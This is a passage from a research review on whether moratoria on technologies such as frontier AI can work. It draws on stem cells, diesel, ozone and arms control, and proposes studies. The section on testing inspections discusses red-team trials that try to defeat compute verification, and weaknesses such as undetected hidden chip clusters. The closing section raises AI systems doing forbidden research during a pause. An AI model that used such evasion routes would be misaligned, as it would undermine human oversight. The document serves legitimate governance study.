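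The ozone research does contain a lesson about how to design a moratorium. The 1987 Montréal Protocol sets a timetable for ending the production and use of nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, and it gives developing countries about 10 to 18 years longer than rich ones, which made it easier for poorer countries to join. A similar delay would be dangerous in a moratorium on a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone built it.

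Sardo and Pfotenhauer's study of diesel cars in Europe shows how a technology can survive repeated attempts to end it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests. Some analysts expected the scandal to end diesel, but the industry avoided outright bans. Sardo and Pfotenhauer partly attribute this to a conflict between two environmental goals. Critics attacked diesel for polluting city air, while its defenders could present it as better for the climate than petrol. The industry also responded to each crisis with a technical fix and a promise of "clean diesel".

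If critics of a new technology disagree about what is wrong with it, its developers could likewise fix the easiest problem during a moratorium and ask to resume. The comparison is limited, however, because millions of people already owned diesel cars and many workers built them. A technology that nobody uses yet has fewer defenders, but its critics cannot measure its harm. Studies of established technologies therefore probably lead readers to overestimate how hard it is to stop a technology early and to underestimate how hard it is to agree that it is dangerous.

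Some of these scholars also consider technologies that never became established. Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, observed that people abandon technical systems more often than one would expect. Their examples include Siemens, which stopped building nuclear power plants in 2011. Sardo and Pfotenhauer cite Felt's research on how Austrians, after the Second World War, built part of their national identity around keeping certain technologies out.

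*Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation*, a 2026 handbook chapter, distinguishes the decline of mature technologies from innovations that never launch ("nonstart") and innovations that fail during their introduction ("rupture"). It also separates systems that weaken without anyone intending it from those that governments deliberately dismantle. Surveys of unbuilt technologies need the same distinction, because otherwise they count failed technologies as examples of restraint.

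### Histories of refusal

Historians of refusal study people who rejected a technology, often after others had imposed it on them. *Techno-negative* (Dekeyser, 2026) begins with machine breakers in ancient Greece and ends with left-wing groups that bombed computer companies in France in the 1980s. In a University of Minnesota Press podcast about the book, Dekeyser says that new technologies have met pockets of refusal "more often than not".

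That may be true, but Dekeyser looked for cases of refusal, so his book cannot show how common they are. It is better evidence of why people refuse. He finds that people refused machines out of anger, disgust or a considered view of how to live, as well as fear, and that disputes over technology were often disputes about who counted as fully human. This is useful for designing a moratorium, because a safety assessment will not satisfy opponents who object on such grounds. Herzog and Parson would call their objection a conflict of principle.

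Histories of refusal offer less evidence about whether anyone can hold back a technology. Dekeyser's examples include MOVE, a Philadelphia commune whose founder rejected electricity and machinery, and Tolstoy Farm, the South African community where Gandhi and his followers worked with hand tools. Both groups gave up technologies for themselves, which did nothing to stop other people from developing them.

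Dekeyser also thinks refusal is harder now. The Luddites objected to particular machines for particular reasons, whereas people today depend on computers for their work and friendships. He calls his position abolitionist, but he wants to abolish a way of thinking in which humans are the masters of their tools, and he is wary of calls to destroy the technology itself. His book is therefore of little help in deciding a moratorium's scope, enforcement or termination conditions. The difficulty he describes is also one reason to act early, since people do not yet depend on a technology that is still in development.

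### How far the gap had closed by December 2026

Researchers have done much of the missing work on how to design a moratorium for AI. Herzog and Parson complained in 2016 that most proposed moratoria on climate engineering did not state their purpose. By contrast, the draft agreement on superintelligence is detailed enough to forbid research into new ways of making chips that nobody could track. It also allows restrictions on other approaches to AI, such as imitating the brain, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

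*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a short pause and a long moratorium as separate strategies and lists unanswered questions about them. These include how inspectors could tell which AI systems are safe to keep running during a moratorium, whether many trustworthy AI systems working on defence could prevent harm from a hostile one, and what would make an international project to develop AI cautiously answerable to the public. Barnett has since taken up the question of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to.

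The new work on AI is less independent than its volume suggests, because some of the studies share authors or come partly from groups that campaign for a pause. Most of the authors also work from theory or analogies. Hatz found 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, but they cover the same few decades, so they can't be counted as separate cases. The companies' own halts in 2026 are the first direct evidence about AI, and the longest lasted only weeks.

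Biology and environmental policy, by contrast, offer dozens of suspensions with known outcomes, but few people have compared them. Herzog and Parson's comparison of twelve cases still appears to be the largest systematic study of moratoria. Maas's list of possible cases of restraint is much longer but still needs a good deal of analysis.

Research on discontinuation is growing faster but still concentrates on old technologies. Recent topics at the University of Twente's *DiscGo* project, one of the main centres for this work, include the end of coal and gas, limits on nitrogen in the Netherlands and the loss of passenger trains in Brazil. The 2026 handbook chapter still describes decline and ending as subjects that mainstream innovation research has neglected.

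Researchers have begun to borrow ideas across these fields. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* recommends using frameworks from the debate about pausing AI to decide the details of Metzinger's ban. Someone planning a moratorium on mirror life could borrow from the same debate, but most of its proposals assume a technology that requires large data centres, which a biologist with a small laboratory does not need.

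## What research would show whether a pause is feasible

Researchers could settle a good part of the dispute about pauses with two methods that other fields already use but hardly anyone has applied to moratoria. Economists measure a policy's effect by comparing the people it covered with similar people it didn't cover, and medical researchers estimate how long patients survive even while many of them are still alive.

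### Lists made before anyone knew the outcome

The most basic unknown is how often people hold back from a technology they could have had. We can't learn this from existing collections of cases, because their compilers looked for examples of restraint. A better study would start with a list of technologies compiled before anyone knew their fate, and trace what happened to each one.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reported how the predictions had turned out. Eight experts rated them independently and judged about 45% accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016). Historians could try to explain why the other 55 or so failed. Human hibernation was among the worst-rated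 predictions, presumably because nobody knew how to do it. Digging and mining with nuclear explosives was also among them, but that needs a different explanation, because the United States had already blasted a huge crater that way in 1962.

Historians would sort the 55 technologies into those that were impossible, too expensive, merely late or renounced. If people had renounced 15, that would be 25% of the 60 technologies they could have had, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A share near zero among the most valuable technologies would favour Dafoe's account of competition, and a share as high as a quarter would favour Maas. The study's main weakness is that forecasters list what they expect people to want. Anything already taboo in 1967 probably never made the list, so the study would underestimate restraint.

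A second list is in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which collects 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s. It counts a technology as existing if anyone had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. This is a good test for a study of restraint, because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. But Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments have tried hardest to restrain, so researchers would have to restore them from the five works. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examines older American predictions, fewer than half of which had come true or were coming true. Their age is an advantage because slow technologies have had longer to arrive.

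### Coding the cases

To compare cases, researchers need the same facts about each. A coding scheme is a fixed set of questions with a limited choice of answers:

| Variable | What coders record |
|---|---|
| Incentive | The gain the decision-maker expected: small, large or decisive |
| Cost | The expected cost of development, as a share of the developer's budget |
| Visibility | Whether outsiders could detect the work by satellite, by inspection or only through informers |
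| Number of actors | How many organisations could have built it within ten years |
| Reason for stopping | Impossible, too costly, redundant, infighting, outside pressure, law or treaty, or concern about harm |

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas warns that people often misread a refusal as a judgement that the technology would never have worked. To guard against this, one team should code the first four variables from documents written before the decision, without knowing what happened next. A second team would code the reason for stopping from minutes, letters and budgets. Where several reasons applied, it would record them all and mark any that were necessary for the project to stop.

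At least two people should code every case independently. Albright's panel agreed about clear predictions, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and disagreed about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder labels 30% of cases as restraint, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.64, which researchers usually consider substantial. A kappa near zero for the reason for stopping would mean that the archives can't settle whether a project ended out of restraint.

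Arms control scholars already have something similar. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using six variables such as how much inspectors may see and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than the others, but Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Readers can change the weight of each variable and see how the ranking changes. A database of restraint should allow this too, because the weights are a matter of judgement.

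The same data suggest why the scheme should include the number of actors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms (95%) in two-country agreements, but under only 53% of the mechanisms in agreements with more parties. But the data cover only agreements that governments reached, so they can't show which disputes over inspection prevented an agreement.

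### How long moratoria last

Survival analysis would correct Kevin Kelly's mistake of leaving out prohibitions that are still in force. Each time a moratorium ends, researchers calculate what share of those that had reached the same age carried on, and they multiply these shares together:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) for every age *t*ᵢ up to *t*.

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of moratoria known to have reached age *t*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ is the number that ended at that age, and *S*(*t*) is the estimated share of moratoria that last longer than *t*. A moratorium still in force counts up to its present age and then leaves the calculation.

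Herzog and Parson's cases, for example, include twelve suspensions with reasonably clear dates, if we count the two halts on nuclear tests and the two on virus experiments separately and leave out embryo research and cloning. By early 2016, five had ended, after roughly 0.6, 1, 3, 5 and 14 years. The other seven continued or had become bans, and were between 1.3 years old (the American pause in funding virus research) and 56 years old (the freeze on Antarctic claims).

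| Age in years | Moratoria that had reached this age | Ended | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 74% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 65% |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 56% |

More than half of moratoria last longer than 14 years, according to a survival estimate that includes those still in force. The five that have ended typically lasted three years. But the estimate is based on famous cases, and most of the long moratoria concern things like whales and Antarctica rather than new technology.

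Twelve cases are also too few to show what makes a moratorium last. A rule of thumb calls for about ten endings per factor, so testing the five variables in the coding scheme would take about fifty moratoria that have ended. The results would support sceptics if moratoria on valuable technologies nearly always ended within a few years, whatever their design, and supporters if good verification or clear termination conditions made moratoria last much longer even where the incentive to proceed was strong. The main threat to the study's validity is that moratoria on technologies nobody wants last longest, which would make a badly designed one look durable.

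The length of a moratorium can differ from the delay it causes, since a ten-year halt on something nobody could build for twenty years may delay nothing. To estimate the delay, researchers would compare the time from first serious proposal to working version for similar technologies with and without a moratorium. They would count technologies that are still unbuilt only up to their present age, as with continuing moratoria. Technologies that take longer to develop have more time to be placed under a moratorium, so researchers would have to count the years before it began as years without one. Otherwise they would attribute earlier delays to the moratorium.

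### One design in full: stem cells after 2001

The American limits on embryonic stem cell research suit a matched comparison because they covered a narrow field, began on a known date and surprised scientists. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, set out to measure how much American research the policy prevented.

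The sample came from a June 2001 report by the National Institutes of Health, published before the announcement, which cited 17 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. A citation database covered 16 of them. Almost any new work that built on this research would have to cite at least one of these papers, so the citations show who was continuing it and where.

For comparison, Furman and colleagues chose 51 important papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference and embryonic stem cell research both took off after American breakthroughs in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. The policy may also have affected other stem cell research, which looks like a closer match, because scientists who lost funding for embryonic cells could switch to it.

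The next step is to estimate what would have happened without the policy. In this invented example, American and foreign scientists published equally in both fields before 2001, and these are the results afterwards:

| Field | American papers | Foreign papers | American papers per foreign paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 200 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Embryonic stem cells | 60 | 125 | 0.48 |

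If American stem cell research had kept pace as well as American RNA interference research, there would have been 125 × 0.8 = 100 American stem cell papers. There were only 60, a shortfall of 40%. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, accounts for both the worldwide growth of stem cell research and a general decline in the American share of science.

The real shortfall was 35–40%. Furman and colleagues also estimated the effect year by year, partly to check that the gap had not opened before the policy. They found that most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003 and that American research then recovered, especially at elite universities and among scientists with foreign partners.

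The most serious threat to this result is that the policy may have encouraged foreign research. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as a chance for their own countries. If the policy had raised foreign output by 20% in the invented example, then without the policy there would have been 104 foreign papers and about 83 American ones, and the true American shortfall would be 28% rather than 40%.

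Vakili and colleagues concluded instead that the policy had no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that American scientists had contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. The two results are compatible, because a shortfall of two or three years nearly disappears in a total for the whole decade. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the United States did well overall but almost lost its ability to compete in deriving new cell lines, the work the policy targeted. A study that measures a whole field can therefore miss the effect of a moratorium on part of it.

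These studies support the sceptics in cases where one rich country only withholds public money. Other funders stepped in, including American states, which provided $250 million in 2007. Legal restrictions may work better. Ten countries with tighter limits, such as Germany and Italy, produced 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. These countries may have been less interested in embryonic research anyway, so this is weaker evidence than the effects of a policy change on a known date. None of the studies measures how long the American limits delayed treatments worldwide. A follow-up could choose milestones in advance, such as the first trial in patients, and compare how long each field took to reach them.

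Researchers could apply the same method to the 2014 pause in funding for risky virus research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* gives the pause's exact scope, so research on respiratory viruses outside that scope could serve as a comparison. But because the pause affected only about two dozen projects, such a study could detect only a large effect.

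Publications may also be the wrong thing to count. *Science, interrupted* compared researchers whose grants had temporarily lapsed with similar researchers and found no detectable change in how much they published. A laboratory can keep publishing old results after its experiments stop, so a study of a short pause should count experiments, staff and spending instead.

A comparison group can keep researchers from greatly overestimating the effect of a restriction. According to *Pathogen Security*, after the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens, the number of anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3. But the figure for *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, also fell, from 26 to 17. The rules therefore can't explain the whole decline in anthrax research.

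### Comparing moratoria with differential development

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann rejected both approaches. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his view that technologies are too intertwined to stop only the bad ones, and that a separation of useful subjects from harmful ones "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". Nobody seems to have tested the two approaches against each other. A fair test needs a common measure, and the best is probably a policy's cost for each year it cuts from the period when a danger exists without protection.

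| | Moratorium | Differential development |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | How much of the dangerous work the scope covers, and how much harmless work it stops | How many of the chosen projects turn out to protect anyone |
| Cost | Lost benefits and the price of inspections | Research funding, and any help it gives to the dangerous technology |
| Enforcement | How many organisations must stop, and how many do | How many organisations must adopt the protection, and how many do |

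Researchers could randomly assign experts to two kinds of panel and give both the same historical file, ending on the date of a real decision. One kind would draft a moratorium, and the other would allocate a fixed budget to protective research, an approach known as differential development. Historians would then score both plans against what happened. Moratoria would do better if the drafts covered most of the harmful work and the research chosen by the other panels mostly failed, and differential development would do better if the reverse happened. The main threat is that panelists might recognize a case and use hindsight, so the files should describe obscure cases and disguise the names.

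Both kinds of panel might do badly. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies even less accurately than they predicted the technologies themselves, and that specific expertise did not help.

### Testing inspections

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an AI pause, but evidence that they would work is limited. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and notes that some are not ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals rely on tools, such as meters inside chips, that do not yet exist at the necessary standard.

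Some trials have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot system that reruns declared work on a rack of chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results are more credible than a company's account of its own product.

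In a good trial, the attacking team would decide at random whether to cheat, and the inspectors would have to say whether it had. Even if inspectors caught all ten attempts in a small trial, we could be 95% confident only that their long-run detection rate was at least 74% (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. False alarms matter too, because a method that wrongly accuses 2% of honest sites would produce about 20 false accusations in 1,000 inspections of honest sites.

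The results would favour supporters of a pause if inspectors caught most cheating even by attackers with a government's resources, and sceptics if inspectors missed inexpensive tricks. The main weakness of these trials is that they test whether inspectors can tell what known chips are doing, not whether they can find secret ones. A government could test that by having one agency hide small clusters of chips on its own territory and another try to find them.

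Trials should also measure how many secrets the inspectors learn. Lawfare reports that the charity OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an approach that limits this. Both sides examine the inspection software beforehand, so they can confirm that it reveals only what they agreed to share.

### Negotiation exercises and interviews

Technical results can't show how much uncertainty a government will accept. An article in War on the Rocks reports that American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about the number of inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need. Each side's figure was a political judgement about risk and did not come from a technical expert.

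Researchers could study such judgements by having teams of former officials negotiate a pause. The researchers would randomly vary the conditions in the model by Roussel and colleagues, such as the size of the leader's advantage and the harm from losing control. They could also vary enforcement, using Finke's distinction between proposals that rely on sanctions and those in which each country holds a key that can shut down the others' AI infrastructure.

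Before talks began, each team would privately say what it would do if it were certain its rival had stopped. If most would continue, the sceptics are right that the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. If most would stop, they are in a trust game and verification could make a pause possible. The results could mislead because the players risk nothing. Researchers could check for this by first running a disguised version of the test-ban talks. If experienced teams reached a very different outcome from the real one, their decisions about AI would deserve little weight.

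Researchers can interview people during a real pause, while they still remember clearly what they did. They could have interviewed AI developers during the halts of 2026, and could still interview the biologists whose projects have been suspended since 2025. They would ask scientists what they had stopped, what they were doing instead and whether they planned to move. They would ask officials what would persuade them to lift the pause. Six months later they would repeat the questions and compare the answers with spending records or computer logs. Widespread evasion would support the sceptics' case, while idle equipment and cancelled plans would suggest that the pause was working.

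People may not admit to breaking the rules, but a method called randomised response can help researchers estimate how many do. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that person broke the rules. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% broke the rules.

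### Published research agendas

The longest published list of questions is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which has about 400. Those on halting AI include:

| Stage | Examples of its questions |
|---|---|
| Preparing to halt | Could an American president stop AI development tomorrow, and under what legal powers? How many false alarms are acceptable? How far could AI models spread before a halt became impossible? |
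| Short pause | Should the United States stop first, or should everyone stop together? How much time must the pause gain? How long would a country need to build a secret data centre or make its own advanced chips? |
| Long moratorium | What would help it survive a change of government? When could one closely monitored project continue? Could governments lengthen the time a cheat would need, for example by dismantling the chip supply chain? |

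The agenda also proposes war games and case studies of how governments have steered scientists away from dangerous work. Most of its questions are understandably about how to make a halt work, since the organisation wants one. Answering them would not show how often other moratoria have worked.

The AI Impacts project on resisted temptations is a broader study of what overcomes a large incentive to pursue a technology, but its cases come from brainstorming and asking around. A list made in advance would be a better source. The questions about timing, scope and repeal in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* would also apply to almost any moratorium.

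### What history cannot answer

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that AI has no perfect historical analogy, partly because the technologies governments restrained in the past often offered only modest short-term benefits. A larger database of past cases would not fix this, because without a case similar to AI, a statistical model can only extrapolate.

History also cannot show how long a pause would hold if AI systems could do the forbidden research themselves, because every past moratorium restrained people, who need salaries and can go to prison. In Gan's model, the time available to respond to cheating depends partly on whether the lagging country learns mainly from its rival or from its own research. Analysts could estimate which source matters more by measuring how quickly companies match one another's advances, but the answer might change once AI did most of the research.

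A disaster might also change what governments are willing to do. But Hatz describes an openness to radical proposals in the early nuclear age that followed a single war, and we can't infer from one case how likely such an opportunity is or how long it would last.

The hardest question is whether restraint would hold for a technology that could kill everyone the first time restraint failed. Historians can study failed attempts to restrict guns or drugs because people survived them. Nobody would survive to record a failure that killed everyone, so the historical record would contain no such failures even if they were likely.
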